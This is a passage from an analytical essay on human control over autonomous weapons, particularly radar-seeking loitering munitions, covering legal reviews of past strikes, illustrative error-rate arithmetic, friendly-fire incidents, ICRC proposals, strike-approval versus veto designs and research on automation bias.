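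Evidence conflicted on whether NATO had warned of the attack. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they had given no specific warning because it would have endangered the pilots, but some foreign journalists had apparently heard that an attack was coming. The committee recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation.

The committee's review was not a court ruling, and it used only documents, most of them public. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee did not interview the people who had directed or carried out the bombing. The committee therefore relied heavily on NATO's own statements when it accepted the military case. Amnesty International cited the RTS attack when it criticized how NATO chose targets and methods.

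A radio receiver could have shown that RTS was broadcasting, but not whether army orders passed through cables in the building, how many technicians were on the night shift, or how quickly the station could resume broadcasting. The legal assessment depended on these facts.

### How many matches are wrong

Even if a system only has to tell whether an emitter is military, it can seem accurate and still direct a large share of its attacks at the wrong objects. In an example with invented figures, an aircraft searches an area with 200 emitters, of which 10 are military. Its system identifies 95 percent of the military emitters as military, but also 2 percent of the other 190. On average, this gives 9.5 correct identifications and 3.8 wrong ones, so 29 percent are wrong. If the system misidentifies 5 percent of the other emitters, it makes 9.5 wrong identifications on average, and half of all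 its identifications are wrong.

In general, suppose that an area has *M* military emitters and *C* others, and that the system matches a fraction *d* of the first and a fraction *f* of the second. The share of matches that are wrong is then

*fC* / (*fC* + *dM*).

The table keeps *d* at 95 percent and changes the other values, which are also invented.

| Military emitters | Other emitters | Others wrongly matched | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
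|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 2% | 9.5 | 3.8 | 29% |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 990 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 95 | 2 | 2% |

The first, third and fourth rows describe identical equipment in different places. A manufacturer can estimate *d* and *f* in trials, but *M* and *C* depend on where a customer sends the weapon. An assessor therefore cannot tell from a claim that a system is "98 percent accurate" how many of its attacks would be mistaken. The ICTY committee thought that a few failures do not make precautions inadequate if the precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. To apply that standard, an assessor should look at the percentage of attacks that hit the right object, because the percentage of civilian emitters correctly ignored can be high even when half the attacks are wrong.

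A second source of evidence can help a great deal. In the first row, if a photograph leads an analyst to reject 90 percent of the wrong matches and 10 percent of the correct ones, about 8.6 correct matches and 0.4 wrong ones remain, an error share of 4 percent. This calculation assumes that a device that misleads the receiver is no more likely than any other to mislead the analyst. It also assumes that human approvers catch 90 percent of the errors, which they may not do in practice.

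Real errors also cluster more than the example suggests. If a profile mistakenly matches one civilian device, it may match every device of the same model, so an area could have no wrong matches or dozens. Even a correctly matched emitter may be an unlawful target, for example if it is a military hospital's radio or if attacking it would kill too many civilians.

In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could lead to a fatal mistake. Patriot units were involved in three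 friendly-fire incidents.

### Errors on the record

In one of those incidents, on 24 March 2003, a US Patriot battery south of Najaf locked its radar on to a US F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile (a HARM), which damaged the radar. US Central Command said that all parties had acted "according to their training", as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported. Nobody was hurt. In Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an official attributed this to the distance between the radar and the main battery.

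The pilot probably knew that a missile battery's radar was tracking the aircraft but may not have known that it was a Patriot, according to an expert cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American, according to an article on the website Trench Art, and the Defense Science Board wrote that the battery was "believed to be" an enemy system. The radar lock was evidence of danger, especially as a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado aircraft the previous night, but it did not show who owned the radar.

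The loss of the Tornado, which killed both crew members, resulted partly from a profile that was too broad. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. According to McCarthy's MIT thesis on the accident, which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the software's criteria could be very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been closer to the threats known to be in Iraq. The aircraft had also failed to answer an electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew knew that the system had classified the object as a missile and had received no friendly reply.

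On 28 April 1999, a NATO aircraft over Yugoslavia fired a HARM in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to it. The missile lost its signal when the radar switched off, and it strayed into Bulgaria, according to the NATO spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. It destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, about 40 miles from the border. The house was empty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, and nobody was hurt.

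By NATO's account, the pilot had identified a real threat. The pilot could not know that the radar would go silent after launch, or where the missile would land if it did. The accident was one of several. In June, a British minister told Parliament that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria during the conflict and that NATO had admitted responsibility for five (Hansard, 1999).

Sometimes instruments show a signal that does not exist. In another incident over Iraq, an F-16 pilot fired a missile after cockpit instruments indicated that an Iraqi radar had locked on to the aircraft. The Pentagon later said that no Iraqi radar had tried to lock on, according to an Associated Press report in the Minnesota Daily. The Pentagon defended the pilot, whose rules of engagement allowed a response to an apparent hostile act.

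A person fired the weapon in each of these cases, so the errors are evidence about the limits of sensors and identification systems, and only indirectly about autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that relied on the same signals would lack the same information. But it would not have to fire to save its own crew, so its designers could make it wait for more evidence.

### The military case for attacking command systems

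In 1999, NATO struck two electrical transformer stations that supplied Yugoslavia's air defences. One powered the network that coordinated the defences, and the other powered a regional operations centre. Disrupting those defences protected NATO's aircrews. NATO also argued that Yugoslav commanders were using the communications network to direct the army and special police who were driving Albanians out of Kosovo. If so, damaging the network might also have protected civilians.

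The alternative to attacking communications is often to attack troops directly, which can be worse for civilians. On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots looking for the forces that were burning Kosovo villages attacked vehicles near Djakovica that they took to be military, killing about 70 to 75 civilians, many of them refugees travelling by car and tractor. A relay on an empty hilltop is easier to identify from evidence gathered beforehand and has fewer people around it. Destroying it might also leave hundreds of soldiers alive but unable to coordinate an attack.

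These arguments are strongest when the attacker knows what the relay carries, and weaker for city-centre studios or shared masts. They do not cover the consequences of a strike that also affects nuclear forces or prevents a ceasefire.

### Nuclear entanglement and ceasefires

Some states use the same satellites, radars and communications links for nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that an attack on a shared system could start a nuclear escalation that neither side intended. A country might attack an American early-warning satellite because it was helping to intercept conventional missiles. American leaders could see this as preparation for a nuclear strike, because the satellite also warns of those. They might also fear losing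 command of their nuclear forces and feel pressure to act before that happened. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir. American officials expressed concern, while a Ukrainian official said that Russia used such radars to monitor Ukrainian weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which shows that escalation is not automatic, but this one case is little evidence of what Russia would have done if it had lost several radars during a direct war with NATO.

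The signal from a shared relay does not show whether the relay also carries orders to nuclear forces. Large early-warning radars are fixed and well known, so planners can exclude them from an attack. Mobile systems are harder to exclude. A missile brigade that can fire either nuclear or conventional warheads may use the same type of relay vehicle as an ordinary artillery unit, and the attacker's leaders may not want a weapon to choose between the two based on a matching radio signal.

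Attacking a headquarters can also make a war harder to stop, because a ceasefire requires somebody with the authority to order it, a way of sending the order, and units that believe it is genuine. When Japan surrendered in 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced the decision by radio and sent princes to commands overseas to confirm it. Armies do appoint deputies to take over when a commander dies, and removing an enemy's leaders might instead end the fighting sooner. *Iraq launches missiles into Kuwait* (Garamone, 2003) cites news reports of an American "decapitation strategy" aimed at senior Iraqi leaders at the start of the 2003 Iraq war.

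A government that wants to negotiate may need to leave some of the enemy's commanders and communications intact. It can instruct its forces to spare a particular headquarters or link, and change that instruction as talks progress. A loitering munition already searching for the type of transmitter used there will keep operating under the old instruction unless someone can contact it or its permission to attack has expired.

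## Authorisation before launch

With advance authorisation, a commander permits attacks on a type of target within a set area and time, and the weapon strikes any matching target it finds there. The ICRC (2021) summarises the benefits that supporters of autonomous weapons see in them: speed, the ability to launch more weapons because each strike does not need an operator, and the ability to continue an attack when communications fail.

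Few armed forces have bought weapons that search for targets after launch. In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Paul Scharre reports in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that, according to officers, the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s because nobody had worked out how to use it. Crews had to know roughly where the Soviet ships were to decide where to fire it, and if they knew that, they could have used an ordinary homing missile. Any searching weapon poses a similar problem, because it is most useful to commanders who know little about the area, and they are the least able to judge what it might hit.

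### What is fixed at launch

Before a Harpy takes off, planners program the area it will circle over and the radar signals it will look for. According to Watts and Bode's catalogue, which relies largely on the manufacturer's material, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling if the radar it is attacking switches off during the dive. The table shows who decides each question in such an attack.

| Question | Who or what settles it | When |
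|---|---|---|
| Which signals count as hostile? | The people who compile and load the signal library | Before launch, perhaps months before |
| Where may the weapon attack, and until when? | The commander | Before launch |
| Which radar does it hit, and at what moment? | The weapon, by matching signals | In flight |
| What happens if the signal stops? | The weapon, by a programmed rule | In flight |
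| Is destroying that radar still worthwhile? | The commander, by forecast | Before launch |
| Who is near the radar? | The commander, by forecast | Before launch |

Nobody reconsiders the last two questions during the flight, and a radar receiver cannot collect the information needed to answer them. The commander therefore has to predict the answers for every radar the Harpy might find.

### What the commander has to know

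The most detailed account of this duty is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, although lawyers disagree. If the attack began only when a radar triggered the strike, the legal assessment would have to be made when no person was involved. The commander must therefore assess every strike that could happen, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole period, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

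Suppose a commander permits attacks on one type of air-defence radar in a valley until dark. The commander needs to know which radars of that type may transmit there and whether any belongs to an ally. The commander also needs to know which other devices emit similar signals, since even a small error rate can produce many wrong matches where civilian emitters greatly outnumber military ones. Finally, the commander needs to know who lives or works near each possible site, who may arrive before dark, and how the receiver behaves in hilly country. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

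The military advantage of a strike can be easier to assess when the strike is part of a larger attack. The ICRC gives the example of a force that sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. The commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, and so does not need to know which radar the weapon will find first. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander must weigh each one separately. Expected civilian harm still depends on the site, because one radar may stand in a field and another beside a block of flats.

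The ICRC also argues that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions, because the attacker has a continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A defender of the Harpy could reply that this duty covers only what is feasible, and that artillery shells cannot be recalled either. But a Harpy may circle for hours, much longer than the few minutes at most that a shell is in flight, and the commander chose to launch a weapon that could not be recalled.

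### The dispute over the Harpy

One side in this dispute says the human decision happens at launch, as it does with a homing missile. A trained person decides to use the weapon, understands what it is built to attack, and is responsible for the result. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, defended the general principle in a 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said the law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous system.

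Horowitz also pointed out how little control a pilot has over an ordinary missile that homes on radars. The pilot fires it believing that there is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, all without human supervision. The radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. On this argument, people who accept that missile have no obvious reason to reject the Harpy.

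The opposing view is that nobody has decided on the particular target, because nobody may know at launch that it exists. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) distinguishes firing a homing missile at a chosen individual target or specific group from launching a Harpy, where the person has chosen only to destroy a general class of targets over a wide area. The ICRC similarly asks whether a person chooses the specific target.

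Horowitz's two statements are compatible, because a person can be responsible for a launch without having chosen what the weapon hits. The ICRC also accepts that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both sides can therefore agree that a human made a decision, but they disagree about whether a decision covering a type of radar is enough when the legality of the attack and its effect on people nearby depend on the particular radar hit.

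A loitering munition differs from a homing missile in how long and how widely it can search. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that its sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than the missile's, and the missile may also recognise only a class of target. A HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so it is of little use unless the pilot already has a radar in mind. Some air-to-air missiles find their target only after launch. The pilot has to make sure that nothing else will be in the seeker's view when it switches on, so that "an aircraft of this kind, in this place, in the next minute" describes only one aircraft.

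A commander can order an equally narrow attack with a Harpy. The hypothetical cases below range from a clear decision about one radar to a decision about a type of radar.

| Launch | What the person knows | What the person has decided on |
|---|---|---|
| A HARM, fired at a radar that is tracking the aircraft | One radar is transmitting now, from a known direction | That radar |
| A Harpy, limited to one site for 20 minutes | A recent photograph shows one radar and its surroundings | That radar, unless another has replaced it |
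| A Harpy, limited to a valley for two hours | Three radars of the type are there, and staff have studied each site | A group of three, but not which one |
| A Harpy, sent over a large region for up to nine hours | Radars of the type are probably somewhere in the region | A type of radar |

Knowing the target matters most when authorising a launch. A small search area and a short flight mainly help keep that knowledge accurate and are poor substitutes for it. A ten-minute search of a single town district could still end in an attack on a radar that nobody knew about. Even a supposedly known target may be misidentified, as when an F-16 pilot in Iraq fired at a radar that turned out to belong to an American Patriot battery.

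Whether the Harpy counts as autonomous therefore depends on the order as well as the weapon, although US policy would class a Harpy with an autonomous mode as autonomous whatever the order. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any force has used the Harpy in that mode. The manufacturer has also worked on a data link that would let an operator designate targets. The Harpy is comparable to a homing missile when a commander sends it to a single radar that staff have recently studied, but not when it searches a region for radars that nobody has found.

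### How an authorisation ages

A decision made before launch relies on facts that may change before impact. A targeted radar may move, or the attacker may cancel the air raid that made the radar worth destroying. Civilians may also enter the area where the explosion could hurt them.

Suppose that staff check the danger area around one radar and find it empty, and that civilians then arrive at random, on average once in four hours. The chance of at least one arrival within *t* hours is

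1 - e^(-*t*/4).

This follows from dividing the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of an arrival in each is about *t*/(4*n*), so the chance of no arrival in any of them is about (1 - *t*/(4*n*))^*n*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(-*t*/4), so the chance of at least one arrival is 1 - e^(-*t*/4).

The second column of the table applies the formula to one site. The third gives the chance that civilians have entered at least one of five possible sites, assuming that arrivals at each site are independent and occur at the same rate.

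| Time since the last check | One site | At least one of five sites |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 2% | 9% |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 19% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 92% |
| 6 hours | 78% | More than 99% |

In this model, risk depends on the number of sites multiplied by the time. Relying on five sites to stay empty for two hours is as risky as relying on one for ten hours. The weapon hits only one radar, so the chance that civilians have entered the area around that radar is still 39 percent after two hours. But a commander who has to vouch for every possible strike must consider the 92 percent chance that civilians have entered at least one of the five areas.

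The time is measured from the last check, not from launch. If a photograph is already an hour old when the aircraft takes off, the risk at the end of a one-hour flight is the risk shown for two hours. Losing the link to the operator makes the problem worse, because newer information can no longer reach the weapon.

The formula assumes that the arrival rate is constant and that one arrival does not make another more likely. Neither assumption is realistic for long. A road may be empty during a curfew and busy an hour later, and refugees often travel together. A commander who knows the local routine can choose a quieter time, but fighting may disrupt that routine.

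The formula also counts people who arrive during the flight but leave before the strike. If people stay for an hour on average, the chance that somebody is there at the time of the strike levels off at about 22 percent, however long the flight. The 78 percent in the table for a long flight is therefore the chance that the original check has gone out of date at some point, and the chance of harming somebody can be much lower.

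### The limits proposed by the ICRC

In 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict the rest. A weapon that compares radar signals with a fixed library would probably fall outside both bans if its users understood the library and the area of use, but the restrictions would still limit how they could use it.

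**Target type.** The ICRC suggests allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, because the status of such objects is relatively stable. A civilian vehicle that carries troops is a military objective only while the army is using it, and that use may have ended by the time a weapon arrives. Most air-defence radars meet this limit, but phone masts and commercial radios do not. A purpose-built military headquarters may be a military objective by nature, but its signals may not identify it. The limit would let commanders authorise autonomous attacks in advance on many air defences, but not on much of the communications network. Even for radars, the commander would have to establish who operates them and whether destroying them offers a definite advantage.

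**Duration, area and scale.** The ICRC wants limits that allow a user to judge a specific attack and be reasonably certain that it will be lawful, but it gives no maximum number of hours, kilometres or strikes. The manufacturer advertises the Harpy with a range of 200 kilometres, but a commander can permit a much smaller area and a shorter flight. Area grows with the square of the radius, so a 50-kilometre radius covers a hundred times as much ground as a 5-kilometre one.

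The scale of an attack depends more on how many weapons the commander orders launched than on the individual weapon, since a Harpy can strike only once. The trailer launcher for Taiwan's similar Chien Hsiang carries up to 12, according to Watts and Bode. If 12 aircraft search the same valley, the commander has to be prepared for 12 strikes.

The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, or places from which an armed force can effectively exclude civilians. Some remote radar sites might qualify, but to establish that no civilians were there, the commander would need evidence other than the radar signal.

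This limit would be the most restrictive of the limits in many wars, and an enemy could exploit it by moving radars into towns. Bode and Watts warn that forces facing autonomous weapons already have a reason to hide in cluttered surroundings, where targets are harder for machines to identify. An attacker bound by the limit could still use other weapons, including those that need a person to approve the strike. An unsupervised search of a town would be no safer for residents because the enemy had moved radars there.

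The ICRC also wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. A Harpy that nobody can contact after launch fails this requirement, however small the area it operates in. Such a weapon is unusual, since the ICRC says that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated edition of the 2025 paper, adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". An expiry time of this kind would prevent a Harpy from searching on an old authorisation, but it would not protect civilians who arrived ten minutes before the strike if the authorisation still had an hour left.

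The ICRC presents these limits as consistent with current military practice, in which forces use most autonomous weapons against military objects and away from civilians. That is true of ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, but less true of a weapon like the Harpy, which can search a wide area without supervision. The limits would therefore change how forces use the Harpy more than how they use most autonomous weapons already in service.

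### Objects and the people beside them

According to a common argument, weapons that attack only objects are easier to justify than weapons that attack people. Scharre and Horowitz write that the two pose "meaningfully different levels of risk" in distinguishing military from civilian targets and avoiding civilian casualties. A tank is unlikely to be in civilian use, whereas a person can become a protected non-combatant within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, which software would have great difficulty recognising. The ICRC accepts much of this argument, which is why it would ban weapons that target people but only restrict those that target objects.

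However, people operate and maintain many of those objects. The ICRC cites its 2020 report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which noted that ethical concerns could also arise over "inhabited military targets" such as aircraft, vehicles and buildings. Soldiers operating an enemy radar are normally lawful targets, so their likely deaths do not make an attack unlawful. But a crew that has decided to surrender may leave the radar transmitting, and the Harpy would receive the same signal as before. Civilian technicians may also be working at the site.

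The argument is therefore stronger on identifying targets than on limiting harm. A receiver can recognise some military radars more reliably than any current sensor can recognise a combatant, but the explosion affects everyone nearby. The argument works best for isolated targets, such as an unattended antenna on a hilltop.

### A study of 24 loitering munitions

The main public survey of human control over these weapons is the 2023 study by Bode and Watts. They catalogued automated functions in 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired, and examined the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They used public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, government statements, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media material.

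Bode and Watts found that many of the munitions seemed to have a latent ability to attack without an operator's approval, although manufacturers say that most require it. They also found that 14 had target profiles for people and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. They concluded that automation appears to have already reduced the quality of human control over some targeting decisions, and that existing practice has set precedents for weaker control without open debate.

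Bode and Watts list only three of the 24 systems as anti-radiation systems: the Harpy, the camera-guided Harop and the Chien Hsiang. Their study is therefore better evidence about loitering munitions in general than about emission homing. They also chose which systems to include, so the figures of 14 and 18 are not reliable estimates for all loitering munitions.

Watts and Bode also acknowledge that they had neither used the weapons nor watched tests of them, that public descriptions of autonomy were vague and sometimes contradictory, and that they did not know which rules of engagement applied or whether forces had used the automated features. These gaps matter most for the claim that human control has declined. The study covers what manufacturers offer and what some forces have reportedly done, but does not measure how well operators made decisions before and after automation. Scharre,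 writing several years earlier, saw no clear trend towards removing people from the choice of targets, and noted that the Harop, a newer weapon than the Harpy, brought a person back into that choice. Both accounts could be right if manufacturers kept the operator while adding software that could work without one.

In an article the following month, Bode and Watts wrote that loitering munitions "appear not to be currently used" as autonomous weapons, but they were more worried about where the industry was heading. Nearly 24 states were producing loitering munitions by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017. The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, had said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". STM, which disputes the UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, had earlier advertised the weapon with both autonomous and manual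 modes.

Bode and Watts recommend that states keep and strengthen "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions, in addition to limits on area and duration. Under this recommendation, a commander could send a loitering munition to search a valley for radars, but a person would have to assess any radar it found before the munition attacked.

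## Approval of individual strikes and the power to stop them

A person may still be able to judge a munition's target before impact, even if nobody knew at launch which object it would hit. Strike approval and the veto both allow this, and the operator, screen and evidence may be the same in each. But if the operator does nothing, a weapon that requires approval does not attack, while one subject only to a veto does.

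### When nobody answers

Suppose that a loitering munition finds an antenna behind a farmhouse and reports it to an operator, who has 30 seconds to respond.

| The operator is | Strike approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Busy with another target | The munition keeps circling and may lose a lawful target | The munition attacks an object that nobody has assessed |
| Unsure | The munition keeps circling until the operator resolves the doubt | The munition attacks unless the operator acts on the doubt |
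| Out of contact, perhaps because of jamming | The munition does not attack | The munition attacks |

The second row matters legally because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a normally civilian object as civilian when they are in doubt about its status. Requiring approval for each strike supports this rule, because an operator who remains in doubt can prevent the strike by not responding. With a veto, the strike goes ahead unless the operator is sure enough of a mistake to interrupt an attack already under way, so mild doubt does not stop it.

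The default matters even if the operator never misjudges a target. In a set of 100 proposed strikes, 29 are wrong, the same share as in the earlier invented example of an aircraft searching among 200 emitters, and the operator has time to examine only 60. If each strike needs approval, about 43 go ahead, all on correct targets, and 28 correct targets are not struck. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, the operator stops 17 wrong ones, but the 40 unexamined strikes go ahead. The munitions then hit all 71 correct targets and about 12 wrong ones, so 14 percent of the strikes are wrong.

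A force that chooses a veto therefore accepts 12 wrong strikes in exchange for 28 correct ones that it would otherwise miss. That may be reasonable for a ship's defences, since a missile that gets through can sink the ship. A communications mast rarely poses such a threat, and it will usually still be there in an hour. A mobile radar that transmits for a few seconds at a time is a harder case, because a force that waits for approval may lose track of it and later lose an aircraft to missiles that the radar guides.

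### What an approver needs

The person approving a strike can make a real decision only with evidence beyond the system's target match, information about nearby civilians, enough time to decide, and the authority to refuse.

A marker on a map shows the approver only that the software found a match. A camera picture, an intercepted message or a report on who is using the site would help the approver check that match. The approver also has to know where each item came from, to avoid counting the same signal twice. This information can be lost as reports move up the chain of command. The NZ Herald reported that in Israel, intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived, and that several officers had long worried that machine learning concealed underlying flaws.

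The person approving a strike needs recent information about civilians at that specific site. A camera above a farm may show an empty yard while a family is eating indoors. Unless somebody has watched the building long enough to know who lives there, the approver has to assume it may be occupied.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found that people relied more on an automated system's answer when they had less time. The study gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to judge whether two faces matched. Participants first answered alone and then saw the system's answer. Comparing faces is much simpler than assessing a strike. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who must answer for AI recommendations that he or she cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds".

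Finally, a refusal has to stop the attack, and doubts have to reach someone who can cancel it. Before the bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, doubts about the target did not reach anyone who could cancel the strike. Approvers who have to justify refusals but not approvals will tend to approve, especially if their superiors measure success by the number of targets hit.

### A time budget

If software proposes 60 strikes an hour to one approver, the approver has one minute to check each. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking every proposal takes 300 minutes of work each hour, so the force needs five approvers. In general, a force that receives *r* proposals an hour, each taking *t* minutes to check, needs at least *rt*/60 approvers.

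Five approvers would be fully occupied, so they could not clear the backlogs that form when proposals come in bursts. If proposals arrive at random and checks average five minutes but vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three minutes with six approvers and under one minute with seven.

A commander with too few people to approve strikes can slow the software, leave some strike proposals unanswered, or shorten the checks. If nobody makes that choice, the checks will probably get shorter, because the software will keep sending proposals.

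The next table shows how the quality of the checks affects 100 proposals, of which 29 are wrong.

| Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | Strikes carried out | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 60% | None | 82.6 | 11.6 | 14% |
| 90% | None | 73.9 | 2.9 | 4% |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 11.6 | 29% |

In the second row, the approver rejects 17.4 of the wrong proposals and leaves 11.6 among 82.6 strikes. The perfect operator who had a veto but time for only 60 cases got the same result, so missing 40 percent of the errors in a full review does as much harm as not reviewing 40 percent of the proposals.

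The last row describes an approver who refuses often but at random. The number of wrong strikes falls because there are fewer strikes, but each remaining strike is as likely to be wrong as before. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that the approver is checking carefully. A very low rate is still a warning sign, because if 29 of every 100 proposed strikes are wrong and the approver refuses only 3, at least 26 wrong strikes go ahead.

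Commanders seldom know what share of proposed strikes are wrong. They could test approvers by inserting proposals they know to be wrong and counting how many the approvers catch, as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans.

### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Researchers have found both, and which one is stronger seems to depend on the people, the task and the information they receive.

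The best-known military cases are the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which American batteries shot down a US Navy jet and a British Tornado, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. It is hard to say how much the crews' trust in the machine contributed, because even a sceptical crew might have fired after receiving no friendly reply from the Tornado.

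Horowitz and Kahn also ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong and was said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. Participants could then change their answer.

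Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those moderately familiar, and 22 percent for the most familiar. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time on AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. These rates include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error. They suggest that a little knowledge of AI may increase an approver's reliance on it, while skill at the task reduces it.

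Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. For trials in which the advice was wrong, a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI predicted rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

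Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it, and cadets are not experienced targeting officers. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their aversion to AI advice, because it seems to count participants as rejecting the advice when they kept a correct answer that the advice matched. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would include those cases.

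Participants in both experiments made up their own minds before seeing any advice, but an officer approving a strike usually sees the machine's proposal first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on human oversight and notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Real approvers might therefore follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

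*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which trained professionals did much worse than the cadets. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

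The error rate of 12 in 40 is close to the 29 percent in the time budget. If approvers caught wrong proposals only as often as the inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings, about 25 percent of strikes would be wrong. At the very experienced radiologists' rate, about 18 percent would be wrong. Rating a mammogram is a different task from approving a strike, but the comparison shows that assuming approvers catch 60 percent of errors is not especially pessimistic.

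By contrast, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes Israeli research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, that found no automation bias. Military personnel were more willing to approve a proposed strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers used a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 people in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

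This is the most realistic military evidence of the group, but it shows only that participants trusted the machine less than they trusted analysts. They might still have trusted both too much. Participants in an experiment also have no queue of further targets and no commander asking for more strikes. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

Other results are also mixed. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people reversed their identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them at random. But *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI labels on a screen had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simulated battles. Those battles were relatively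 straightforward, and participants felt confident in what they saw for themselves.

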